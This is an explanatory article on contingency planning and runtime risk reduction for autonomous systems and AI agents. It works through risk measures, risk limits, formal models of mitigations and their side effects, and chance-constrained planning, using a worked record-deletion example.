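# Contingency planning and runtime risk reduction for autonomous decision-making

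## What it means to lower the risk of a planned action

Contingency planning means deciding in advance what to do if a plan goes wrong, as airlines do when they load enough fuel to reach a second airport. Autonomous systems, machines and programs that choose their own actions with little human direction, can do it while they run. A delivery robot, a driverless car or a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with digital tools) may estimate that its next action is riskier than its operators allow. It can then drop the action or use runtime risk reduction, which means keeping the action and adding safeguards, such as a check, a backup copy or a prepared stop, until the remaining risk is low enough.

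Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines risk this way. The EU's AI Act does too, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

### The decision loop

The planned action is what the system would do if it added no contingency actions. A contingency action is one the system adds to a plan to lower the plan's risk. The risk limit is the highest risk the system may accept, and people set it before the system runs.

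1. The system proposes a planned action. An agent that tidies a company's database, say, proposes to delete a batch of old records.
2. It estimates the risk of that action.
3. It compares the estimate with the risk limit, and acts if the estimate is within it.
4. If the estimate is too high, it adds a contingency action. The database agent might copy the records first.
5. It estimates the risk again, now for the deletion and the copying together.
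6. It acts if the new estimate is within the limit, and otherwise returns to step 4. When it has no useful additions left, it holds the action or asks a person.

Safety engineers have long reduced risk more slowly, at the design stage. ISO/IEC tells designers to identify each hazard, estimate and evaluate its risk, and reduce that risk until it is tolerable. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose that the machine do part of this work while it runs. Designers who cannot know the conditions of use have to assume the worst, so their machines stop when they could safely have continued. A machine that assesses its actual situation can tolerate a fault that is harmless there, or change its behaviour so that an accident would be less severe. Schneider and colleagues present this as a vision with some working parts, and they concede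 that strong evidence is still lacking that machine-learned perception will always work as intended.

The running loop is not new either. For two decades, self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as conditions change, has followed a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with people supplying the goals. Most such systems choose the option with the greatest expected benefit, and some also consider the resources needed to make the change. But Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, found that they rarely estimate risk when they decide. Older systems therefore mostly lack steps 2 and 3.

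Step 6 needs care because holding and asking have drawbacks too. The robot in *CATWAY* (2026) executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. If only two states of the world are possible, one in which executing is right and one in which it is wrong, the robot executes when the probability of the first is above one threshold, refuses when it is below a lower threshold, and asks in between. People are also slow to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can search for a missing requirement itself or ask a busy human, and proves that the best policy is to search until a fixed number of attempts have failed and then ask. Sometimes the agent should keep searching while it waits.

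### Adding actions instead of blocking them

Many safeguards for software agents only block actions. The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail explains why it blocked an action, and the agent may then propose a different one. If the guardrail approves nothing within a set number of tries, the task ends and counts as a failure. The agent may well add a precaution in response to the explanation, but the guardrail does not check for one.

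*Insuring Every Action* (2026) criticizes conventional controls for only permitting or forbidding each action. It proposes pricing each action against a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses it, and downgrading or escalating any action whose price does not fit within the reserve. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives one kind of feedback when the agent should update its plan and another when it should refuse the task. *CASEL* (2026) chooses a response based on the probability of failure multiplied by the consequence. In its worked example, three tool calls are equally likely to fail but differ in their consequences, so one runs directly, one runs first in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), and one waits for a person's approval.

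Blocking has an advantage over the loop because it needs only one accurate risk estimate. The loop needs two, one for the planned action and one for the plan with its additions. It also tests several additions, and with enough tries, one may pass only because its risk was underestimated. Keeping some rules outside the loop is a sensible protection. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses risk only to rank actions that the hard security rules already permit, so a mistaken estimate cannot authorise a forbidden action.

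### Precautions, fallbacks and contingent plans

A contingency action is either a precaution or a fallback. A precaution happens before or alongside the planned action, as when someone photocopies a passport before posting it to an embassy. A fallback stays ready and happens only if a stated event occurs. For example, a neighbour hands over a spare key only if the owner gets locked out. Most fallbacks depend on an earlier precaution. Somebody had to give the neighbour the key, and restoring a database from a copy requires someone to have made the copy.

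Residual risk is the risk that remains after the system has accounted for its contingency actions and everything they change. A cyclist who wears a helmet, for example, can still break a wrist. The *Policy Algebra* paper calculates the residual risk of an agent's action separately for each type of threat, from the threat's likelihood, its impact and the exposure that remains after controls. This helps because a control usually reduces one threat without affecting others. A sandbox helps protect against unexpected code, but preventing data leaks from the agent's memory requires limiting what the memory holds. ISO/IEC also warns that a measure against one risk must not create another intolerable one. Such side effects are the main difficulty in modelling contingency actions.

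A contingent plan has branches, and the system chooses which one to follow based on what it observes. The standard example is to try Western Avenue, but use Ashland if Western is blocked. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996), the source of this example, identifies three assumptions that kept the planning programs of the previous twenty-five years from producing such a plan. These classical planners assumed that the starting conditions were completely known, that every action had a predictable outcome, and that only their own actions changed the world. Under these assumptions, it is already known whether Western Avenue is blocked, so the plan doesn't need a second route.

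Their own planner, Cassandra, relaxed the first two assumptions. It begins by planning as though the world were predictable. When the plan comes to depend on one outcome of something uncertain, Cassandra copies the goal for each other outcome and plans a separate branch for it. It also inserts a decision step, which was the new idea. This step's precondition is knowing which outcome has occurred. Cassandra treats that knowledge as a goal like any other, so it schedules an action to obtain it. In the driving example, the plan sends the driver to the junction of Western and Belmont to look at the traffic before choosing a route.

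Pryor and Collins wrote a planning program, Cassandra, that did not use probabilities. It prepared for every known outcome that affected its goal, however unlikely, and they left open how to decide whether an outcome was worth planning for. One way to decide is to estimate the plan's risk, set a limit, and prepare for an outcome if ignoring it would put the plan over that limit.

### Three measures of risk

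The loop compares the estimate with the limit, so both have to use the same measure of risk. Three measures are common. The probability of failure is the chance that something goes wrong. Expected loss is the average loss over all outcomes. Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a pavement route or a road route, and consider 100 equally likely runs of each. On the pavement, it scrapes something in 10 runs, and each scrape costs 10. On the road, it has a collision in 2 runs, and each collision costs 40. All other runs cost nothing.

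| Measure | Pavement route | Road route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 10 | 16 |

The road has a lower probability of failure and a lower expected loss than the pavement, but a higher average loss over its worst five runs. Those five runs include both collisions, each with a loss of 40, and three runs with no loss, so their average is 16. If each collision caused a loss of 60 instead, the road's expected loss would rise to 1.2, above the pavement's, and the road would be better only in its probability of failure.

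For a loss X and a worst fraction β, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define the average of the worst outcomes as the smallest value, over all numbers z, of

E[ z + max(0, X − z) / β ].

When β is 1, this is the ordinary expected loss, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Akella and colleagues recommend measures of this kind because both extremes work poorly for robots. A rescue robot that plans for the worst case may find no path through the rubble, while one that plans for the average may take a path on which it occasionally gets stuck and fails its mission. They also point out that a probability of failure is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. It therefore has the same weakness as other averages when harm is rare, and it also ignores severity. A chance constraint requires the probability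 of failure to stay at or below a given number. With a limit of 5%, it would accept the road route and reject the pavement, whether the loss from a collision is 40 or 40,000.

The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is harder to estimate, though, because only one run in twenty contributes to it. The same amount of testing therefore gives a much rougher figure. The accuracy of any of these estimates has to be tested in simulations and benchmarks.

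### Who sets the limit, and what "acceptable" means

An autonomous system should have no control over its own risk limit, because it could then always raise the limit instead of taking a contingency action. Someone else has to set the limit, and safety engineering offers more guidance on how to choose it than on what it should be.

ISO/IEC uses "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms for the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Standard-setters may set that level by weighing the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, and they should review it when better technology becomes affordable.

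Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires more than keeping risk below a limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable region of risk, a broadly acceptable one, and between them a region where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. An autonomous system that follows the loop as described stops adding precautions once its risk estimate is within the limit, whereas the British test would have it continue as long as another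 worthwhile precaution is easy to add.

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and AI built into certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 9* page says risk management must bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". That judgement falls to the provider, the company or body that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The Act does not define "acceptable", but it ranks the measures, with safer design first, then controls for risks that design cannot remove, then information and training for users. Article 9(8) also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, which is the closest the article comes to a numerical risk limit. These requirements are not yet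 binding. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal article on the draft, criticized this vagueness early. It called the Commission's approach unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The final text refers to "relevant" residual risk and limits the provision to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which partly meets the objection.

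van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, try to supply the missing definition for autonomous robots. In their account a residual risk is acceptable if the possible harm has credible limits, if someone can publicly justify tolerating it, and if the assessment stays open to revision. On this view a low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair. Nor is the size of the risk enough to settle the matter, because it also counts who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it. No single number can express all that. A risk limit is better understood as the part of the judgement that a machine can check.

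### The record deletion in numbers

Suppose the operators of the agent that is about to delete old records have set a limit of 3 on expected loss (the figures are invented). A mistake has a probability of 0.08 and would cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 0.08 × 100 = 8. A guardrail that can only block actions would stop the deletion because 8 is over the limit.

In the loop, the agent looks for something to add, and the obvious candidate is a backup. This one restores everything after 75% of mistakes and nothing after the other 25%. One reason a backup can fail is that a mistake can go unnoticed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) observes that a rollback starts only when an error appears, and a change that silently goes wrong produces no error. With the backup in place, the expected loss seems to fall to 0.08 × 0.25 × 100 = 2, and the agent may proceed. A backup that worked after fewer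 than 62.5% of mistakes would not have been enough.

The deletion also improves by the other measures, but the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes falls only from 100 to 40, because two deletions in every hundred still end in the full loss. The expected loss of 2 is correct only if making the copy uses no resources and adds no risk.

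## Formal models of contingency actions and their side effects

The copy in the record-deletion example adds risk because someone could get hold of the data in the second location. Suppose a leak has a probability of 0.02 and would cause a loss of 60 (invented figures, like the others). The expected loss of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 raises the plan's total from 2 to 3.2. This is above the operators' limit of 3, so the agent is still not allowed to proceed, even though the backup removes three quarters of the risk from mistakes.

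An agent can reach this conclusion only if its model of the backup can represent the leak. The leak is a side effect, meaning a change that a contingency action causes besides the risk reduction the system added it for. Researchers have defined contingency actions in several ways, and the leak is a useful test of these definitions because some let the agent identify it before acting, while others let the agent identify it only too late or not at all.

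### Hazards that switch each other on

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) models a machine's dangers as a set of hazards, each of which is in one of three phases (inactive, active or mitigated). A leaking battery in a driverless car is an active hazard. It becomes mitigated when the car has stopped at a repair shop, and inactive after the repair. A risk state lists the phase of every hazard at one moment, so a machine with two hazards has nine risk states. A contingency action is a transition from one risk state to another.

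Side effects are easy to write down in this form, because one transition can reduce one hazard and worsen another. In Gleirscher's example, a robot hand with oil on its fingers grips a heavy object harder to keep it from slipping, and the extra pressure may damage the object. The general rule is that mitigating one hazard activates another. The backup follows this rule, since the copy mitigates the loss of records and activates the exposure of data. Gleirscher lists the rule as useful, but the accompanying software tool, YAP, did not yet support it. YAP did support a related rule, in which one active hazard prevents the mitigation of another, as when a car with failed brakes cannot brake to avoid a collision.

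It is harder to say whether the new risk state is better than the old one. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2017) counts an action as a mitigation only if at least one hazard ends in a better phase and none ends in a worse one. An endangerment is the reverse. The backup is neither, because it improves the phase of one hazard and worsens that of another, so the states before and after it are incomparable. This is a fair description of a trade between two harms, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should make that trade.

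For such decisions, Gleirscher and Kugele attach numbers to the transitions: the probability that a mitigation works, the time or energy it takes, the probability that a hazard becomes active, and the severity of each possible accident. From these they calculate a "minimum" risk priority, which is the probability of reaching any accident multiplied by the severity of the mildest reachable accident. For the deletion with its backup, the possible accidents are a permanent loss of records (probability 0.02, severity 100) and a leak (probability 0.02, severity 60). The minimum risk priority is therefore about 0.04 × 60 = 2.4, which is below the limit of 3, while the expected loss is 3.2, which is above it. A minimum is the wrong figure to compare with a risk limit because it can only err by understating the risk.

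Gleirscher's 2019 framework offers another way to rank risk states, by severity alone. Each hazard has a range from its mildest to its worst expected consequence, and a risk state gets the smallest range that covers all its active hazards. Any two states can then be compared. The ranking ignores probability, though, so a leak that happens in 2% of runs counts as much as one that happens in 90%. It also counts two separate harms of equal size as one, since they cover the same range. Gleirscher points out this second flaw and suggests adding an artificial hazard that both harms activate and whose severity is the sum of theirs.

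A contingency action sometimes puts the machine in a situation its designers never analysed. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) divides driving into situations, such as overtaking or leaving a tunnel, and gives each its own set of risk states. A car that runs low on fuel while overtaking may make an emergency stop. This puts it in the situation "halt", or possibly in a low-speed situation that nobody has yet described, where a different list of hazards applies. Even in a known situation, general highly automated driving, ten hazards produced 7,128 risk states and 51,984 transitions, far too many for engineers to check by hand for unwanted trade-offs between risks.

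### Side effects put off or left out

Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, put side effects off until later. Their method helps a committee of experts manage the risks of a medical AI system during its development. Each risk r has a score q(r) between 0 and 1 that combines its likelihood and its severity, for instance by multiplying them. A mitigation is an action that changes the score to

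q′(r) = q(r) − ε, where ε is greater than 0.

This definition assumes that a mitigation always works and affects only its target. Brayé and colleagues acknowledge that a mitigation can introduce new risks but leave those to the next phase of development, when the committee draws up its list again. Their program then searches for the highest risk scores that the system's ethical requirements still allow. These scores show the committee how far it must reduce the risks. The program has variables for the likelihood and severity of each listed risk, but none for a mitigation's cost or the risks it creates.

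This is acceptable in a development project because the committee reviews the system again before anyone deploys it. A running agent has no such review before its actions take effect, so by the time it adds the leak to its list, the copy exists and may already have leaked. Solvers are fast enough for an agent to do better. When risk was measured as likelihood multiplied by severity, the fastest solver took less than a second on each of the randomly generated test problems, which had up to 500 risks.

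Another weakness of the scoring is that it uses a weighted average of the relevant risks to assess each ethical requirement, so a mitigation with a small side effect can score better than the same mitigation without one. Suppose the limit for privacy is 0.4 and the only privacy risk has a score of 0.5. If a side effect adds a second privacy risk with a score of 0.1 and the same weight, the average falls to 0.3 and the system passes, even though it has become more dangerous. Summing the risks instead of averaging them avoids this problem.

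Some planning researchers account for the effort a contingency action takes, but not the new risks it brings. *Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) describes an agent that inspects its finished plan for weak points. It looks first for conditions that many steps depend on but that the plan establishes only once, then for events that could destroy those conditions, and then for "anticipatory actions" that would reduce the harm. In the paper's example, an agent has to walk across a grid in a strong wind. All eight of its moves require that it can move, and on four occasions a gust could blow it into a sandpit, which would take three actions to dig out of. The agent can prepare by buying and packing a grappling hook, which takes two actions.

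They value the hook by the share of the identified events that it addresses, multiplied by the share of the saving that is left after paying for it:

(4 / 4) × (1 − 2 / 12) = 0.83.

The 12 is four gusts times three digging actions, so the formula assumes that every gust traps the agent. If each gust does so only with probability p, the hook saves 12p actions on average and takes 2, so it is worth having only when p is above one sixth. But the score is 0.83 whatever p is. It also counts the time spent buying and packing the hook but not any harm the hook might do, so a hook that could injure a bystander would score the same as a harmless one. For the backup, the score would count the copying time but not the leak.

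### A danger counter and a comparison with doing nothing

The leak does appear in the planning model of Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, provided that someone has described the conditions for it. They add a danger counter d to an ordinary planning problem. Some actions carry a condition and a whole number δ, and when the agent takes such an action while its condition holds, the counter changes:

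new d = old d + δ.

Otherwise the counter stays as it was. A plan is safe if it reaches its goal and the counter ends at or below a set maximum. Putting a knife on a table raises the counter only if a child is near the table. Similarly, copying records could raise the counter if outsiders can read the backup store, and deleting records could raise it if no copy exists.

Linking danger to the state of the world is an advantage because the same precaution can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Zhang and colleagues used the counter to test 23 language models, and even the best planner often chose dangerous plans. Most of their tasks need one extra action to be safe, such as opening a drawer for the knife. In others, the extra action creates the danger, such as when a robot reheats food that is already at the right temperature.

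The counter has no probabilities, so a 2% chance of a leak has to count as either a leak or no leak. The model also permits negative values of δ, for actions such as cleaning up a spill. Since only the final value matters, a plan could leave a knife beside a child for ten minutes, put it away, and end at zero. It could also offset one kind of harm with an unrelated good deed. In the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set the maximum at zero and treat any triggered danger as a failure, which is safer.

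*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines an action as having a side effect if it changes the probabilities of what happens to certain outside things, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change by itself. A contract lists these outside things, which can include financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes intended results, so the deletion itself is a side effect. It is also narrower because it excludes effects on anything the contract does not list. If the contract lists the company's own database but not the outside storage that holds the copy, making the copy has no side effect. A check that only reads data also has no side effect, however long it takes.

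Chen measures an action's risk as the risk if the agent takes the action, minus the risk if it takes a safe default instead, such as saving a draft rather than sending an email. The contract fixes the default beforehand so that the operator cannot choose one that makes the action look less risky. Both risks assume a fixed policy for what the agent does next, and that policy determines whether a precaution counts as raising or lowering risk. Making a copy before a possible deletion, for example, raises the expected loss from 0 to 1.2 if no deletion follows, but lowers it from 8 to 3.2 if the deletion happens whether or not the copy is made.

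The second version includes the leak in its definition, but the total can still leave it out entirely when the agent judges its actions one at a time. Chen gives no credit for reducing risk, so a backup that lowers the expected loss counts as zero. The deletion then counts as 2.0, because the copy can leak whether or not the agent deletes the originals, and the leak cancels out of the comparison. The total is therefore 2.0. It reaches the correct 3.2 only if the agent assesses the backup as though nothing will follow it.

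### The value of an action depends on the rest of the plan

*Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, describes a case in which a sensible contingency action becomes a mistake when the plan around it grows. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to try to remove that block. Removing a block earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. Looking at the table costs $1, and there are 300 turns in which to press a button.

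With only one block on the table, the best plan is to press, look, and press again if the block is still there. A block that remains after the first press must be greasy, so a second press succeeds with probability 0.1 and is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. With 300 blocks, the best plan is to press every button once and never look. A second press would use up a turn that could go to an untouched block. Pressing for an untouched block succeeds with probability 0.55 and is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53, so retrying loses $45 by comparison, even though the block, the arm and the button are the same as in the one-block case.

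A planner could avoid such errors by evaluating the whole plan in every state of knowledge the agent might reach. Pollock calculates that this puzzle has about 10^744 such states, too many for any computer to list, although people see the answer at once. He therefore favours planners that build small plans separately and provisionally assume that their expected values can be summed. The planner then searches for interactions that make this assumption false and changes the plan where it finds them.

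For contingency actions, this means that their value is not a fixed quantity like the ε of Brayé and colleagues. It is the difference between two whole plans:

value of an action = expected loss of the plan without it − expected loss of the plan with it.

Both plans have to include everything else the agent intends to do. A catalogue that lists a standard risk reduction for each precaution is therefore unreliable, unless someone measured those reductions in plans much like the current one.

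### Comparing harms of different kinds

The calculations so far put lost records and leaked data on one scale, where a leak is 60% as bad as a lost batch of records, a figure someone had to choose. Gleirscher observes that a machine with a single scale will always pick the least severe expected outcome, and that critics have long disputed this kind of ethics because consequences are hard to predict and compare.

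Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, keeps the scales separate. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with its own measure of how badly a plan breaks it. A rule against hitting pedestrians might use the square of the speed at impact, and a rule about keeping in lane might use metres. Each rule also has its own risk measure, such as the expected value or the worst case, and its own limit. What counts against a plan is only the excess over the limit:

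excess = max(risk − limit, 0).

Some rules outrank others, and some pairs are unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on a rule, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons never form a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If at least one plan stays within all its limits, the best plans are exactly those that do.

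The method also allows for people who react to what the machine does, and in the main example their reactions make a precaution dangerous. A driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement. With probability 0.001, one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. With probability 0.009, one steps out only if the car slows down, because slowing looks like giving way. If the car keeps its speed, the expected violation of the pedestrian rule is 0.001 × 225 = 0.225. If it slows gently, a collision would be milder, at 175 instead of 225, but ten times as likely, so the expected violation rises to 1.75. Slowing therefore reduces the worst-case violation but makes the expected violation nearly eight times as high. In a risk model that treated the pedestrians' behaviour as fixed, slowing would have appeared better by both measures.

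The car can also brake hard, which disturbs traffic and passengers, or move one metre sideways. Both actions score zero for collisions, but the collision rule covers only pedestrians, and no other rule in the example mentions oncoming traffic. Yet Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania in which a car swerved around a fallen person and hit an oncoming car. The model ignores harms that no rule covers, just as Chen's ignores harms outside its contract.

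In the record deletion example, a rulebook might limit expected loss to 3 from missing records and 1 from leaks. The plan exceeds these limits by 5 and 0 without the backup, and by 0 and 0.2 with it. If missing records rank higher, the plan with the backup is better. If leaks rank higher, the plan without it is better, because no amount of loss from missing records can outweigh the 0.2. If neither ranks higher, the rulebook doesn't settle which plan is better, and a person has to choose. This avoids an arbitrary exchange rate between the harms, but strict ranking can produce results that few people would accept. Separate limits also allow harms to accumulate, since a plan that causes ten different harms passes if each is just within its limit.

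Pollock objects to thresholds in general because setting one well requires finding the best plan first. Otherwise, the threshold may be so demanding that no plan qualifies, or so lenient that the planner settles for a needlessly poor one. Wongpiromsarn regards a threshold on collision risk as an advantage, because once the risk is acceptable, traffic flow and comfort can influence the choice. Pollock's objection is weaker for risk limits, since people set them by asking what harm they would accept, not what the best plan could achieve.

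### The record deletion completed

On the single scale, the deletion with its backup has an expected loss of 3.2. The agent looks for another precaution and finds a check, in which another program reviews the list of records before the deletion. The check catches half of all mistakes, which then do no harm, but the delay adds a loss of 0.4. The agent makes the backup in every run.

| Plan | Loss from mistakes | Leak | Delay | Total |
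|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| With the backup | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| With the check | 4.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| With both, if they fail independently | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| With both, if the check catches only mistakes the backup could have repaired | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Neither addition is enough alone, but together they bring the plan within the limit if they fail independently, meaning that the check is equally likely to catch mistakes the backup can repair and mistakes the backup cannot. The loss from mistakes is then 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 1.0.

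It is often wrong to assume that the check and the backup fail independently. If the agent selects the wrong table, the check will probably catch the mistake, but the staff would also notice it and restore the table from the backup the same day. If the agent selects a few records that look old but that an auditor will need next year, the check may pass them, and nobody may miss them until the backup has expired. The two safeguards then cover the same obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones. In the extreme case, the check catches only mistakes that the backup could have repaired. Adding the check then makes the plan worse, because the loss from mistakes stays at 2.0 and the delay raises the total to 3.6.

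Everything depends on the share c of the unrepairable mistakes that the check catches:

total = 2.0 × (1 − c) + 1.2 + 0.4.

The check's benefit outweighs its delay only if c is above 0.2, and the check brings the plan within the limit only if c is at least 0.3. If the check and the backup fail independently, c is 0.5. A supplier would probably report that the check catches half of all mistakes, but that figure is compatible with any c from 0 to 1, and so with any total from 3.6 down to 1.6. To measure c, operators have to test the check on mistakes that the backup failed to repair, and a good backup leaves few of these.

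The same dependence affects the other measures of risk. With a harmless backup, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is 40. If a leak and a permanent loss never happen in the same run, the leak raises this average to 64. With the check added, it is 44.4 if the safeguards fail independently and 64.4 if the check catches only repairable mistakes.

### When another action is certain to help

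An added action is certain to lower the expected loss if the smallest reduction it could bring is larger than the largest loss it could add. The reduction must be calculated with every other safeguard already in place. The added loss must include the effects of new hazards, delay, other people's reactions, and any weakening of the other safeguards, which is easy to overlook. For example, if staff review the list less carefully because a backup exists, and the probability of a mistake rises from 0.08 to 0.12, the expected loss from mistakes with the backup is 3.0 instead of 2.0.

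This test is demanding for the check. The backup can repair 75% of mistakes, so a check that catches 75% or fewer might catch only those and add no benefit. A check that catches 80% must catch at least 5 of the 25 unrepairable mistakes in every hundred, which makes c at least 0.2, just enough to offset the delay. Above 80%, the check is certain to lower the total, however the two safeguards depend on each other, and at 82.5% it is certain to bring the total down to 3. With evidence about the dependence, a much weaker check would be enough.

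This certainty also extends only to the harms listed in the model. If the model omits one of an action's side effects, no calculation can establish that the action lowers total risk.

### Why adding more actions need not converge

Adding safeguards cannot always bring an agent below its limit. Suppose the agent can add any number of checks to the backup, each of which independently catches half of the remaining mistakes but adds 0.4 to the total. The total is 3.2 with no checks, 2.6 with one, 2.5 with two and 2.65 with three. With five it is 3.26, above the limit again. The total eventually rises because each check catches fewer mistakes than the one before but still adds 0.4. The checks also do not reduce the leak. If the limit were 2.4, no number of checks would meet it.

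A series of mitigations can also bring back the original risk. To prevent the leak, the agent might encrypt the copy. The company could then lose the key, which would make the copy useless, so the agent stores a second copy of the key somewhere else. Anyone who finds that key can read the data, so a leak is possible again. Gleirscher calls such sequences mitigation-endangerment cycles, and in 2017 left open how to keep a vehicle's exposure to them small.

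Gleirscher and Kugele's strict definition of mitigation rules out cycles. If every step improves some hazard and worsens none, the agent can never return to an earlier risk state, and because there are finitely many states, it must eventually stop. But the definition also rules out the backup and most other precautions that have side effects.

A looser rule allows trades that lower the estimated total by at least a fixed amount. If the deletion starts with an expected loss of 8 and each addition must lower it by at least 0.1, the agent can make at most 80 additions, because the expected loss cannot fall below zero. The agent may reject a pair of actions that help only in combination, and it may stop while the plan's expected loss is still above the limit. If it stops above the limit, it has to hold the deletion or ask a person.

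## Proofs that bound a plan's probability of failure

The record deletion had so few possible outcomes that a person could add up the losses by hand. A plan with several decisions has many more. A planetary rover, for instance, may examine a slope, cross it if the soil seems firm or go around it if the soil seems loose, and then face another slope. Planning algorithms can search through such plans and prove that the one they return keeps the probability of failure within a limit. The proofs apply to a model of the rover and its surroundings, so the actual probability of failure may exceed the limit if the model is inaccurate.

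### Planning with a belief

The rover can't directly observe how firm the soil is, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it after every action and sensor reading. The standard model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each state is to produce each reading, and what reward the system earns. A plan in this model assigns an action to every belief state the system might reach. It is therefore a contingent plan, like those of Pryor and Collins's planner Cassandra, but with a probability on each branch.

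Operators can put a chance constraint on the whole plan, with a limit Δ on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive this probability, which they call execution risk. It obeys a recursion:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ p(o) × er(b after o).

Here r(b) is the probability, under belief b, that the system is already in an unsafe state. The sum runs over the possible observations o, each with probability p(o). The risk of a plan is the risk now, plus the chance of surviving now times the average risk of the branches. Both p(o) and the later beliefs are conditional on the system having survived so far.

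Suppose the rover's sensor reads "firm" with probability 0.9 and "loose" with probability 0.1. Crossing fails with probability 0.01 after "firm" and 0.3 after "loose" (invented figures). If the rover crosses whatever the sensor reads, the plan's risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039,

which is above a limit of 0.02. The rover could instead take a detour after "loose", and the detour fails with probability 0.05. The risk is then

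0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014,

which is within the limit. The detour is a fallback, and reading the sensor is the precaution that makes it possible. Taken every time, the detour would be riskier than crossing blindly, at 0.05 against 0.039. It helps only because the plan keeps it for the slopes where crossing is most dangerous. If the rover also had a 0.005 chance of failing before it reached the slope, the total would be 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.014, or about 0.019, and the plan would still pass.

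### How RAO* searches

With three actions and three possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan involves 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) histories. Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO*, avoids examining most of them.

1. The search starts with a graph that contains only the current belief.
2. It picks an unexplored belief that the best plan so far could reach. It adds every action available there and the beliefs that would follow from each observation.
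3. It gives each new belief two quick estimates, one of the reward still obtainable and one of the risk still to come. Both are optimistic, so the reward estimate is never too low and the risk estimate is never too high.
4. It removes any action that would break the limit even if the optimistic risk estimates were correct.
5. It works back to the start, recalculates reward and risk along the way, and chooses the most rewarding remaining action at each belief.
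6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the best plan contains no unexplored beliefs.

MIT News' *Automatic contingency planning* illustrates an optimistic estimate with a journey by car. If driving in a straight line at the maximum allowed speed would still get the traveller there too late, no real route can be fast enough, so the planner can reject every route without calculating its delays. Step 4 is safe for the same reason. If an underestimate of the risk exceeds the limit, the true risk does too, so the search never rejects a plan that the limit allows. Santana later developed optimistic approximations for uncertain durations that a computer can evaluate thousands of times faster than the exact distributions.

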